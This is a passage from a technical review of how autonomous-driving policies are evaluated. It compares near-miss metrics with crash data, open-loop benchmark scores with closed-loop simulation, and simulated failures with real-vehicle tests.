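The counts differ by a factor of up to 26, so a conflict-to-crash ratio from one simulator cannot be applied to another. The rankings agree much better. All four simulators produced more conflicts at the second intersection than at the first at every time of day, and all four produced the same order of morning, midday and evening at the first. At the second, midday had the most conflicts in all four, but the order of morning and evening varied. The shared rankings could still be wrong, because some vehicles drove through each other in all four simulators.

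For *Validation Analysis of Traffic Simulation Safety Metrics with Real-World Crash Data*, Oikonomou and Yannis simulated traffic on 122 roads in central Athens and extracted the conflicts with the same software. They sorted the roads into low and high risk twice, first by simulated conflicts and flows, then by crash records for 2017 to 2019. The two classifications agreed on 107 roads (87.7%), which they describe as high accuracy. But the crash records put only 15 roads in the high-risk group, so labeling every road low-risk would also have been right for 107 of the 122.

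The simulation put 16 roads in the high-risk group, while 15 roads had high recorded risk. Since it misclassified 15 roads in all, 8 roads must have been in both groups, compared with about two expected by chance. The simulation therefore identified high-risk roads better than chance, but it missed 7 of the 15. Oikonomou and Yannis attribute the errors to roads for which they had no traffic data to calibrate the simulation. The high-risk roads were also much longer (1,342 metres on average, against 229), and crashes were counted per road, not per kilometre. As in British Columbia, some of the agreement probably comes from traffic volume and road length, not from how dangerously people drive.

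Tests of the extreme value method against crashes are smaller. Songchitruksa and Tarko found a "promising relationship" between their estimates and recorded crashes in Indiana, but the uncertainty was large. Their simplest models predicted too few crashes, often none, until they let the fitted curve shift with traffic and the number of short gaps in each block. Cavadas and colleagues used a driving simulator, where people can crash safely. One hundred volunteers overtook slower cars on a two-lane country road, completing 1,287 manoeuvres and causing nine head-on collisions. In another 463 cases, they returned to their lane less than 1.5 seconds before meeting the oncoming car. For collisions and near misses combined, the observed chance of a crash was therefore 9/(463 + 9), or 1.91%.

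The researchers fitted the curve to the 463 near misses without using the crashes, and two versions of the model predicted crash chances of 1.95% and 1.98%. Both are close to the observed chance, but nine crashes are too few for a strict test. The 95% interval for the observed chance runs from 0.67% to 3.14%, so an estimate half or one and a half times as large would also have fallen within it. For rear-end collisions, the model predicted 0.33%, against an observed 0.40%, but the observed figure comes from only two crashes, and the researchers had chosen a way of preparing the data partly because it predicted better.

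Anis and colleagues applied the method to recordings from Waymo's sensors at two busy locations in each of San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Each recording lasts only 20 seconds, so they took the lowest TTC for each pair of vehicles instead of for each block of time. Their version of TTC takes steering into account. They found between 45 and 108 near misses per location, 422 in total. Most of the vehicles in such recordings are ordinary cars near the Waymo vehicle, so the results mainly describe human traffic, not Waymo's policy.

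The recordings are anonymous, so the team could not look up real crashes. Instead, they checked whether a model fitted to part of the data predicted the number of severe near misses in the rest. Across the six locations, the model predicted a total of 83 encounters with a TTC below 0.9 seconds, and 76 occurred. It predicted 22 below 0.5 seconds, where 15 occurred, and about 5 below 0.2 seconds, where 2 occurred. The counts below 0.2 seconds are very small, but the overestimate grows proportionally as the encounters get closer to a crash, which is where the method has to extrapolate. The estimate of k also depended on the choice of model. In Phoenix it was −0.55 in the simplest version and about 0.02 in one that included the vehicles' speeds and accelerations.

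*Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (Anis, Zhou and Lord, 2025), a later study by the same group, covered 28 sites along a road in Miami and added near misses with kerbs and central reservations. Given one risky and one less risky encounter, its model ranked them correctly 75% to 89% of the time, depending on the type of site and near miss. But the "crash occurrence risk" it estimates is the probability that TTC falls below a threshold. The study therefore shows that vehicle movements can predict severe near misses, but does not test whether severe near misses predict crashes.

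### When the driver is a policy

The number of crashes per conflict depends on how well drivers avoid a crash once a conflict has begun, and a learned policy may be much better or worse at this than a human. In the car-following example, the cars were 15 metres apart with a closing speed of 10 m/s. A driver who takes 1 second to react has only 5 metres left and must brake at 10 m/s², which is more than the car can manage. A policy that reacts in 0.2 seconds still has 13 metres and needs to brake at only 3.8 m/s². The TTC was 1.5 seconds in both cases, but only the human crashes. A crash-to-conflict ratio learned from human drivers would therefore overestimate this policy's crashes.

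The ratio of crashes to conflicts among human drivers can also underestimate a policy's crashes. Suppose humans crash once in 20,000 conflicts, and a policy gets into half as many conflicts over the same distance. The human ratio predicts half as many crashes. But if the policy fails to recognise the other road user in one of every 5,000 conflicts, and crashes each time, it will have twice as many crashes as the humans. Jiao and colleagues expect the problem to grow as more vehicles on the road run software from different manufacturers. They add that driver assistance may also change what people perceive as risky.

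An alternative to using the human ratio of crashes to conflicts is to fit an extreme value curve to the policy's own near misses. Faster reactions then show up in the data as fewer close encounters, and the method doesn't assume that the policy crashes as often per conflict as a human would. But it does assume that crashes are more extreme versions of the near misses in the data, and a failure to recognise a pedestrian is a different kind of event. If that failure happens in one of 5,000 conflicts, a sample of 422 near misses, like the one from Waymo's sensors, has a 92% chance of containing no cases, and the fitted curve will then not account for it.

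Yan and colleagues avoid the problem in another way, by judging metrics against whether any manoeuvre could still prevent a crash. This depends on the road and the vehicle, not on who is driving, so it means the same for a human and a policy. Their calculation assumes that the other vehicles do not react and that the car perceives them perfectly. Situations with no way out also end in a crash, so they are about as rare as crashes. The standard is good for checking other metrics but doesn't provide the larger number of events that makes near misses attractive.

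Jiao and colleagues instead make the measure depend on context. Their model learns how close road users normally get in a given situation and rates an encounter by how unusual it is. They trained it on lane changes on German motorways, and it still gave useful warnings for near-crashes recorded in ordinary American driving. This is good evidence that such a measure can carry over to other roads and other types of conflict. However, all the drivers were human, and even a correct estimate of how unusual an encounter is for a policy would not show how often that policy crashes in such encounters.

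Near misses are easier to defend as a way to compare two versions of the same policy. If both versions crash in the same share of their conflicts, the one with fewer conflicts has fewer crashes, whatever that share is. The share is plausibly the same after a small change to how the car plans its path, but this is much less plausible after retraining the whole model, because the new version may fail to recognise things the old one recognised.

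## Whether quick tests predict fuller simulation

Many published scores for driving policies, including most NAVSIM scores, come from open-loop tests, which are quick and give the same result every time. A closed-loop test in CARLA takes hours per model, and two runs of the same model can differ by about 5 points of Driving Score, according to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*. It makes sense to check whether an open-loop score predicts closed-loop results before comparing it with risk on real roads. Early scores, which measured distance from a human driver's path, mostly didn't predict them. NAVSIM's score seems to rank policies better, but the part that counts collisions contributes little to the ranking.

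### Why the two kinds of test disagree

In a closed-loop test, a policy has to cope with the results of its own errors. Suppose that at each step it adds a new error of b metres to its distance from the lane's centre, and multiplies the distance it already had by 1 + a. After T steps it is

b × [(1 + a)^T − 1]/a

metres off. With b = 2 cm and a = −0.1, the policy removes a tenth of its existing error at each step and never drifts more than 20 cm. With a = 0.1, the same new errors take it 1.1 metres off course after 20 steps and 8.9 metres after 40. An open-loop test starts every plan from the human driver's position, so it measures b and reveals little about a. The two policies would get similar scores.

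*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in 269 turns at junctions from three closed-loop simulators, HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey, which reconstruct recorded streets. Four policies planned 86% to 95% of NAVSIM's turns successfully but completed only 9% to 68% in closed loop, depending on the policy and the simulator, even though the closed-loop rule for success was more lenient. One policy's plans strayed from the human driver's path in 2% to 3% of frames when it planned from the human's positions, and in 12% when it planned from positions it had reached by itself.

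The researchers then rotated the car by 4° at the entry to the junction, towards the side each policy handled worse. This made three policies fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they had previously passed. Correcting each plan by the car's heading error, usually one or two degrees, turned 36 of 71 failed turns into passes, while the same correction in a random direction did so for 3. These interventions are better evidence for compounding errors than a correlation would be, although they cover only three policies. About a tenth of the failed turns ended in an at-fault collision with another vehicle. More often, the car left the road or hit something beside it.

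Errors also lead to more dangerous traffic situations. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) found that the policy SimLingo had much shorter times-to-collision when it controlled the car on Bench2Drive than in its training data. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) gives a mechanical reason why quick tests can mispredict simulation results: a plan can score well by passing close to the recorded positions, even if the car's controller can hardly follow it.

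Recorded traffic causes a different problem because it can't react. If a policy cuts in closely, the replayed car behind carries on as recorded, whereas a real driver might brake hard or swerve. And if a policy waits too long for a gap, a four-second test ends before the delay matters. Making the traffic react doesn't fully solve the first problem. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes replayed traffic as too aggressive, because it ignores the policy's car, and simple reactive traffic as too passive. In the paper's simulator, the human driver's recorded path scored 94 out of 100 with replayed traffic but 80 with reactive traffic, presumably because the other cars were no longer in their recorded positions.

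### Scores based on distance from a human driver

For *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 models to steer a car in CARLA and compared each model's steering error on recorded drives with the share of trips it completed. With the usual squared error and a single forward-facing camera, the correlation was only 0.39 in absolute value. It rose to 0.77 when the recordings included images from cameras pointing 30 degrees to each side. These images resemble what a car's front camera records after the car has drifted off course.

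Two of the models had similar average errors, but one completed most of its trips while the other crashed on every trip. It typically crashed because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. An average over thousands of images can hide such a brief mistake. The researchers excluded the half of the models with the largest errors, which narrowed the range of errors and probably lowered the correlations somewhat.

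Dauner and colleagues found an even worse result on nuPlan, a benchmark of recorded drives. The benchmark's open-loop score measures how closely an eight-second plan matches the path the human drove, while its closed-loop score covers collisions, progress and comfort.

| Planner | Type | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 |
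| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 92 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules, with learned corrections | 84 | 92 |

For the first six planners, the rank correlation between the two scores is −0.77, so those that scored better in open loop mostly drove worse. The open-loop score can also double without any change in driving. PDM-Hybrid uses PDM-Closed's plan, but a learned model adjusts the part more than two seconds ahead. The simulated car's controller uses only the first two seconds, so both planners drive identically, yet the adjustment raised the open-loop score from 42 to 84.

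Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, tested a small network that received no images, only the car's own motion and a driving command. On the nuScenes dataset, its plans were on average 0.35 metres from the human's path, and 0.37% of them collided. UniAD, a well-known policy that uses cameras, had the same collision rate and an average distance of 0.46 metres. The human was driving straight in 73.9% of the data, so continuing as before was usually right. The small network did worse only when the researchers also counted plans that crossed the edge of the road (2.9%, against 1.6% for UniAD).

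### Variants of one policy

Aich and colleagues repeated Codevilla's comparison on 36 harder CARLA routes, which averaged 1.5 km. They used 82 variants of TransFuser, a policy that combines camera images with laser scans. The variants differed in their networks, sensors and length of training. In some, the researchers randomly switched off 10% to 30% of the network's units.

Two measures that had done relatively well in Codevilla's study did worse here. One checks whether the policy chose the right direction out of left, straight and right, and its correlation with the Driving Score was 0.22. The other counts errors that are large relative to the human's steering, and reached 0.56. Aich and colleagues proposed giving more weight to errors the policy makes when it is uncertain. For each recorded moment, they run the policy several times with different units switched off and calculate the variance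 u of its answers. They then average

u^γ × error

over all moments, where γ controls how much uncertainty matters, and combine several averages of this kind. The result had a correlation of 0.69, which is 0.08 above the best earlier measure.

A correlation of 0.69 means the measure accounts for about half of the variation in Driving Score. That may be an overestimate, because the researchers optimised the combination's weights and describe no test on models left out of the optimisation. Deliberately impaired variants also differ from each other more than the versions a developer would normally choose between, which tends to raise correlations.

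The team also tested a version of the uncertainty-weighted error on two small vehicles. One was a robot on a level floor, where it faced traffic lights and mechanical toys that crossed its path. There, the measure correlated better than the alternatives with every outcome. The other was a radio-controlled car among pedestrians on a plaza. There, the measure predicted success best, but a plain average of steering and throttle errors predicted the Driving Score better. These physical tests are useful, but their conditions are very different from those of full-sized cars in traffic.

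### Eight methods on two benchmarks

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* compares published results instead of running new tests. It covers eight methods that have scores on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive.

| Method | Collision part | Progress part | PDM Score | Driving Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 98.6 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
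| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 84.3 | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 98.1 | 81.8 | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| WoTE | 98.5 | 81.9 | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 98.3 | 78.7 | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| UniAD | 97.8 | 78.8 | 83.4 | 45.8 |

The rank correlation between the PDM Score and the Driving Score was 0.90, and the two scores ranked 25 of the 28 pairs of methods in the same order. Among the parts of the PDM Score, progress had the highest correlation with the Driving Score (0.83), followed by staying on the drivable area (0.71), time-to-collision (0.59) and avoiding at-fault collisions (0.45). Multiplying only progress and drivable area also gives a correlation of 0.90, so the collision part doesn't improve the ranking of these methods.

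The correlation between distance from the human's path and score was −0.36 across seven methods, a partly different group under Bench2Drive's stricter protocol. A negative correlation is expected, since smaller errors should go with higher scores, but with only seven methods, one this weak could easily be chance.

The 0.90 also depends heavily on which policies are included. Adding one more, DrivoR, lowers the rank correlation to 0.58. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) reports a PDM Score of 93.7 for DrivoR, higher than any of the eight, but a Driving Score of only 61.0. The comparison may be unfair to DrivoR, because its developers never tested it on Bench2Drive and Löwens and colleagues had to reimplement it. Aich and colleagues calculated the PDM Score for their own variants in CARLA and found that its correlation with the Driving Score was lower than their 0.69.

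### Caution, progress and the SafeDrive result

SafeDrive ranked first on collisions, drivable area and time-to-collision, and third on the PDM Score, but only fifth on the Driving Score. The study attributes the lower rank to SafeDrive being too cautious. A slow plan loses few points in a four-second test, but on a whole route the car may miss a green light, wait through the red, and be penalized for driving slowly or running out of time.

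That could well happen to a cautious policy, but it doesn't fit these figures very well. The eight Driving Scores come from Bench2Drive's own protocol, which doesn't penalise slow driving. SafeDrive also made more progress on NAVSIM (84.3) than VADv2 (82.3) and Hydra-NeXt (81.8), which both beat it in closed loop. The reason for its low Driving Score is therefore still unknown.

*Lao Siji*, which ran seven policies on HUGSIM, shows the conflict between caution and progress more clearly. The unmodified openpilot model had the best no-collision score, 0.819, but its frequent stalling inflated that score, and it completed only 22% of its routes on average.

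### What the weak collision correlation means

The figure of 0.45 comes from comparing NAVSIM's collision part with the Driving Score, which also depends on how far the car gets. It therefore does not show that the collision part fails to predict real collisions. A fairer test would compare open-loop collisions with closed-loop collisions, but only real driving can test the link to real collisions.

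Eight methods are also too few for a precise estimate. The correlation of 0.45 has a rough 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.9, which includes the 0.83 correlation for progress. Excluding SafeDrive raises the correlation from 0.45 to 0.67.

The collision scores are also saturated, meaning they are so close to the maximum that they hardly separate the methods. Six of the eight lie between 98.1 and 98.6, so small differences decide their order. These differences can still matter for safety. Going from UniAD's 97.8 to SafeDrive's 99.5 cuts the points lost to collisions by more than three quarters.

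A policy can get a high collision score on NAVSIM without detecting any other road users, which is stronger evidence against that part of the benchmark than the correlation is. Löwens and colleagues replaced DrivoR's camera images with stored information from earlier drives at the same place, so the policy had information about the road layout but none about the traffic around it. It still scored 98.3 on collisions, the same as VADv2 and Hydra-MDP, and 91.1 overall. The researchers attribute this to the policy's cautious driving and to the car's initial speed and acceleration, which often indicate whether the human driver was already braking. On Bench2Drive, where every route starts from a standstill, its Driving Score was 34.7, compared with 61.0 with cameras.

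A more direct test is to improve a policy's open-loop quality and see whether it drives better in simulation. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) used a model trained only on open-loop quality to choose between a policy's candidate plans. In 100 AlpaSim scenes, this policy made more progress, left the road less often and had a higher average score, but it collided slightly more often.

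### How far the results carry over

Open-loop results may be more useful within one family of models. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* cites a 2025 study in which Waymo researchers increased the data and computing power for a single model design. Open-loop error and closed-loop failures followed a power law, so a given percentage reduction in one went with a fixed percentage reduction in the other. This relationship did not hold across different designs. Even within one design, more data and computing power probably improve most abilities at once, so the result does not show that open-loop error can be used to identify the safer of two models of the same size. The 82 TransFuser variants were also closely related, yet the usual measures predicted their Driving Scores only moderately well.

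A policy's results also depend on which closed-loop simulator is used. On AlpaSim, the policies in *Lao Siji* with the highest PDM Scores did much worse than two that had trained in that simulator. Gao and colleagues similarly found that policies completed 64% of turns on the simulator that their developers had trained or reported on, and 36% on the other two. By their figures, the six released policies rank in nearly opposite orders on AlpaSim and HUGSIM, with a rank correlation of −0.84, although many of the differences on HUGSIM are within the margin of error. One of the six, WA-JEPA, has a PDM Score of 91.7 and completed 68% of the turns on HUGSIM but 9% on AlpaSim.

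## Whether failures in simulation are the failures that happen on the road

A closed-loop simulator can report a failure that would not happen on a real road (a false alarm), or pass a policy that would fail in the same situation in reality (false confidence). False alarms waste engineers' time, but false confidence can lead them to deploy a dangerous policy. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the difference between simulated and real driving. About three quarters of them try to reduce that difference, but only 34 report safety outcomes such as collisions. Studies with small cars have found both kinds of error, but there are still too few tests with full-size vehicles to show how often either happens in traffic.

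### Sensing, motion and other road users

The reality gap has three main parts: what the policy senses, how its vehicle moves, and how other road users behave.

Some simulators skip sensing and give the policy the true position of every road user. The policy then never overlooks a pedestrian, which makes its safety score too good. With rendered images the score can be too good or too bad, because a policy trained on real images may misread artificial ones. *DecoupleGS* (2026) compares the plans that UniAD made from real camera images with its plans from four simulators' versions of those images. The minimum time-to-collision was 3.5 seconds with the real images, but 3.3, 2.9, 2.8 and 2.4 seconds with the simulated ones. Some near-miss studies use a threshold of 3 seconds, and three of the four simulated figures fall below it while the real figure does not. The test was open-loop, so the difference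 came from the images alone. The simulator that the paper introduces gave the closest match.

A simulator needs a model of the car's brakes, steering and tyres, and a small error in that model can change whether the simulated car crashes. Suppose a simulated car brakes from 50 km/h at 8 m/s², travels 12.1 metres and stops 1 metre short of a pedestrian. If the real car manages only 7 m/s², it hits the pedestrian at about 11 km/h. The simulator records a near miss, or nothing if the score counts only collisions.

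Whether a simulator overstates or understates failures involving other road users depends on how it models traffic. Replayed traffic produces false alarms because it can't react to the policy, while simulated drivers that always give way hide the policy's mistakes.

Errors in different parts of the simulator can also cancel out. Brakes that are too weak and simulated drivers that give way too often might together produce the right crash rate for one policy. A new policy that brakes less and relies more on others to give way would then look safer than it is.

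### One small car in four kinds of test

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tried to separate these parts. They used a Donkey Car, a small open-source vehicle, with a camera and a depth sensor. They also built its digital twin, a simulated copy of the car and its track. The car had to stay on an indoor track and steer around stationary obstacles, in four kinds of test:

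- In pure simulation, the car, its surroundings and its sensor data were all virtual.
- In vehicle-in-the-loop tests, the real car drove around the room, but its software received simulated sensor data for the car's current position.
- In mixed reality, the real car drove with real sensor data, into which the researchers blended virtual objects.
- In the real test, the car drove with unaltered sensor data.

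They tested two driving systems. The end-to-end system was a neural network trained on 50 laps of real driving to turn camera images into driving commands. The modular system used a fixed grouping rule to find obstacles in the depth data, then planned a path around them. Only the end-to-end system is a learned policy in the sense used here.

On the easy course, the obstacles were on straight sections, where the car could detect them early. On the hard course, one was in a bend and another just after it. The third course was in a different room, with a background that the end-to-end policy had never encountered. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the lane.

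| Course | System | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | End-to-end | 0 of 5 failed | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Easy | Modular | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard | End-to-end | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard | Modular | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| New room | End-to-end | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
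| New room | Modular | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Simulation was right only in the rows with no failures, and wrong in all three rows with any. For the end-to-end policy, it overestimated the risk of failure on the hard course and underestimated it in the new room, so no fixed correction to its failure rate would have corrected both errors.

The end-to-end policy had learned from real images, and the simulated ones looked very different, which probably explains its simulated failures on the hard course. On a common measure of image similarity, where identical images score 1, simulated images of the obstacles scored 0.21 against real ones, and mixed-reality images scored 0.93. In the new room, the policy left the real track about 37% of the way round. The researchers think this weakness did not show up in simulation because the simulated scenery did not reproduce the change of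 surroundings.

For the modular system, the researchers could test the cause directly by bypassing obstacle detection and giving the planner the true positions of the obstacles on the hard course. The real car then completed all eight runs, as did the simulated one. The planning and steering were evidently good enough, and the four real failures came from perception. In simulation the depth data were too clean for these errors to occur. Bypassing detection also reduced the distance between the simulated and real paths from 1.37 metres to 0.25 metres, by a measure that compares the shapes of whole paths.

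The simulated car also moved differently from the real one. With the same throttle commands, the distance it covered was off by 30%. Its left turns had a 45% smaller radius, and its braking distance was 12% shorter. Putting the real car in the loop removed most of these errors, but the end-to-end policy still failed all five runs on the hard course, so sensing mattered more than motion in this experiment.

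Each figure comes from a few runs on a single course. If simulation and reality had the same failure rate, a split at least as uneven as 0 of 8 against 4 of 8 would occur about 8% of the time. For 5 of 5 against 0 of 5, the chance is under 1%. The repeats show that the result is stable on that course, but they provide little evidence about other courses.

Tests with a small indoor car also leave out much of what makes driving dangerous. The obstacles did not move, there was no traffic, and in the motion tests the car averaged about 0.6 metres per second. Errors in braking and tyre grip have little effect at such speeds, so the finding that sensing matters most may not hold on a motorway. The simulator's graphics were also fairly simple, which Lambertenghi and colleagues say may have widened the gap. They still expect similar problems, though different in size, with industrial simulators and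 full-size cars.

Mixed reality did best, but it was also the most like the real test, since it used the real car and mostly real sensor data. It makes staged obstacles safer to hit, but it needs a vehicle and runs no faster than real time, so a developer can't use it to drive millions of miles overnight.

### The earlier study with damaged images

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a Donkey Car with its digital twin on the simple task of keeping to an empty track. During the drive, they corrupted the camera images with effects such as blur, noise and artificial fog. They tested three network designs against 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths each, running the same 285 tests in simulation and on the real car. They scored each failure by whether the car got back onto the track and how early it had gone wrong.

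The severity of failure was the same in simulation and on the real car in 165 tests (58%). It was worse on the real car in 76 and worse in simulation in 44. The car left the track for good in 191 real tests and 152 simulated ones, so the simulator was too optimistic overall. The researchers also tried adversarial attacks, which add a small pattern to the image to mislead the network. By contrast, these attacks caused worse failures in simulation in 16 of 36 tests and worse failures on the real car in none. Real images vary more, which probably makes such patterns less effective.

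In a follow-up, the networks failed 25 of 86 tests on the real car that they had passed in simulation, which is the most useful figure for judging false confidence. The team also measured each network's uncertainty in simulation by randomly switching off units, as Aich and colleagues later did. Repeating only the 42 tests with higher uncertainty would have found 21 of the 25 failures. Uncertainty in simulation can therefore help identify which passes to distrust, although the team checked this on only one track.

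Unlike in the 2025 study, Stocco and colleagues trained one set of networks on simulated images and another on real ones, so each drove in the surroundings it had learned. This design avoids failures caused by showing artificial images to a policy trained on real ones. But it doesn't show how a single policy would behave in both settings, which is what a developer wants to know. The two sets of networks gave statistically indistinguishable steering commands during normal driving, yet the cars took different paths.

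### Tests with full-size vehicles

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compared simulation with a full-size automated car at a test site in California. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian dummy started to cross, hesitated and walked on. The researchers varied when the dummy set off, how far it walked before stopping and how long it waited. They simulated many versions in a digital copy of the site and repeated a selection on the track.

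Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of those that were safe in simulation, 93.3% stayed safe on the track. The simulator was therefore useful for finding dangerous cases, although more than a third of its warnings were false alarms. The 6.7% of safe cases that became unsafe on the track are more worrying than the false alarms. The smallest counts that fit these percentages are 5 of 8 and 14 of 15, so a single run could change the percentages a lot. The researchers also picked the cases to represent different kinds of behaviour, so the percentages are not rates for ordinary junctions.

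In *Cam2Sim*, Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) tested an end-to-end policy on a 450-metre residential street in Munich. A neural network steered a Volkswagen Passat while a separate controller held the speed at 20 km/h. The car completed all three real runs. In a CARLA copy of the street with ordinary computer graphics, the same network failed all three runs, after 20% to 23% of the route. When the researchers replaced the graphics with images reconstructed from the real recording, it completed all three.

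This result supports the small-car finding that unrealistic images cause false alarms. It can't show whether better images prevent false confidence, because there was no real failure to reproduce. The simulated drive also didn't match the real ones especially closely. With reconstructed images, the car was outside the corridor of the real drives 67% of the time, by an average of about half a metre. That did no harm on this street, but a half-metre difference could determine whether a car clips a cyclist.

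Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Real-AD*, put policies trained entirely in CARLA into a full-size Ford van. They converted the van's camera images into the kind of overhead map the policies had trained on, and translated the policies' outputs into commands for the van. They compared two policies, DriveVLM-RL and VLM-RL, which differed mainly in their training reward.

| Test | DriveVLM-RL | VLM-RL |
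|---|---|---|
| Simulated routes completed successfully | 8 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Simulated routes that ended in a collision | 9 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Collision severity in simulation | 1.5 km/h | 5.8 km/h |
| Real success, following a car | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Real success, passing an obstacle | 16 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Real success, stop sign | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Safety driver intervened at stop sign | 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

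DriveVLM-RL was clearly better on the road. Huang and colleagues note that it also had the higher success rate and less severe collisions in simulation, so the ranking was the same in both settings. But VLM-RL had slightly fewer simulated collisions, and anyone who looked only at that number would have chosen the worse policy. DriveVLM-RL also succeeded on only two more of the 30 simulated routes than VLM-RL, far too small a difference to predict the one at the stop sign. With only two policies, even a random score would rank them correctly half the time.

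The failures in simulation and on the road don't match because the tests differed. In simulation, 13 of DriveVLM-RL's routes and 16 of VLM-RL's ended when the policy ran a red light, and the simulated routes produced no stop-sign failures. The real tests were short, isolated scenes without traffic lights, driven at no more than 15 km/h, all at one site on one day. The experiment shows that a policy trained in simulation can control a full-size vehicle in simple scenes, but not that the simulator predicted which mistakes the policy would make.

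### Whether simulated traffic behaves like real traffic

These vehicle tests involved at most a few other road users, and the small-car tests involved no moving traffic. Most evidence about simulated traffic instead comes from comparing it with recordings. The best-known comparison is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition that began in 2023. Each entry receives about a second of recorded traffic and generates 32 possible versions of how every road user moves over the next eight seconds.

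The score uses those 32 versions to estimate how likely the recorded outcome was. If a car was driving at 10 m/s at some moment in the recording, and 8 of the 32 versions put it in the same narrow speed range, the estimated likelihood for that moment is about a quarter. The challenge repeats this for other features, including acceleration, distance to other road users, time-to-collision, collisions and leaving the road, and takes a weighted average. Generating several versions matters because a driver at a junction may reasonably turn or wait, and a model that always predicts one safe choice scores poorly when the driver makes the other.

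This is a sensible test of ordinary traffic, but emergencies are so rare that they hardly affect the average. If one recorded scene in 10,000 contained an emergency, a model that was perfect in ordinary traffic and completely wrong in emergencies would lose only 0.01% of the possible score. A simulator used for safety tests needs to reproduce how drivers react in emergencies. For example, when a policy brakes without reason, the result depends on how quickly the driver behind notices and whether that driver brakes or swerves.

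More recordings would help, but each one shows only how people responded to what happened. If the recorded car drove through a junction without stopping, nobody knows how other road users would have reacted had it stopped halfway. A learned policy can create such situations more often than human drivers do, or in different ways. The simulator's traffic model must then extrapolate from human traffic, and its realism score gives little information about how well it does so.

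Recordings of crashes and near-crashes contain some of the missing reactions. In the review by Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 13 studies deal with the realism of crash scenarios, compared with 50 on the behaviour of surrounding traffic more generally. Crash and near-crash recordings mostly show how people react to other people. Only driving among the public can show whether they react the same way to a driverless car.

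### What developers' realism figures measure

A common way to validate a simulator is to repeat a real drive in it with the same software and measure how far the simulated path drifts from the real one. *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) does this for 50 short drives in which the car follows another vehicle or another vehicle cuts in. The developers compare runs in which the software interprets simulated sensor data with runs in which it receives the real drive's perception results, which helps separate errors in the sensor simulation from errors in traffic and vehicle motion. The result is an average drift, which doesn't show how often the simulator misses real failures.

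Waabi, a company that develops driverless trucks, announced in 2025 that its simulator was 99.7% realistic. The figure comes from comparing the truck's behaviour on real drives with its behaviour in digital copies of the same drives. Close agreement is good evidence that the sensing and vehicle models work together under the conditions of those drives, but it doesn't show that the simulator reproduces 99.7% of failures. Even a simulator that matched the real pass-or-fail result in 99.7% of tests could miss every failure, if the real truck failed 3 of 1,000 tests and the simulated truck passed all 1,000.

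Test tracks let developers check dangerous situations that are rare on the road. Waymo stages conflicts on a closed track, such as a car pulling out suddenly, and uses the sensor recordings to build simulations for its collision-avoidance tests. Engineers can then compare the simulated braking with what the vehicle did on the track. A match is stronger evidence about emergencies than agreement on ordinary drives. The comparison tests how well the simulator reproduces the sensors and the vehicle much better than how well it reproduces other people's behaviour, because drivers and dummies on a track follow a script. The evidence is also weaker when new software takes a path far from the recorded one.

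Official test programmes limit their claims in a similar way. Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, checks the simulation model and also uses physical tests, but it allows the simulated car to have perfect perception. Passing therefore gives no evidence about the kind of failure that the small modular car had on the hard course. United Nations guidelines recommend that developers compare virtual and physical tests and justify any conclusion that goes beyond the conditions they compared.

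Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues propose that developers run matched tests in simulation and reality, then publish the counts for all four combinations of passing and failing. These counts would show how often a policy passes in simulation but fails in reality, which an overall realism percentage can't show. They also want routine cases reported separately from those close to the limit, where a small error can change the result. With enough matched drives, developers could also correct the simulated failure rate.

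## Correcting simulator results with matched real drives

A matched pair is one situation that the same driving software handles twice, once on a real road and once in simulation. Waabi uses such pairs to measure how realistic its simulator is, but the pairs can also be used to correct a simulator's estimates. If the simulator is good enough, correcting its estimates this way can replace hundreds of real drives, but so far researchers have shown this only for averages over ordinary driving, not for crashes.

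### The control-variate estimator

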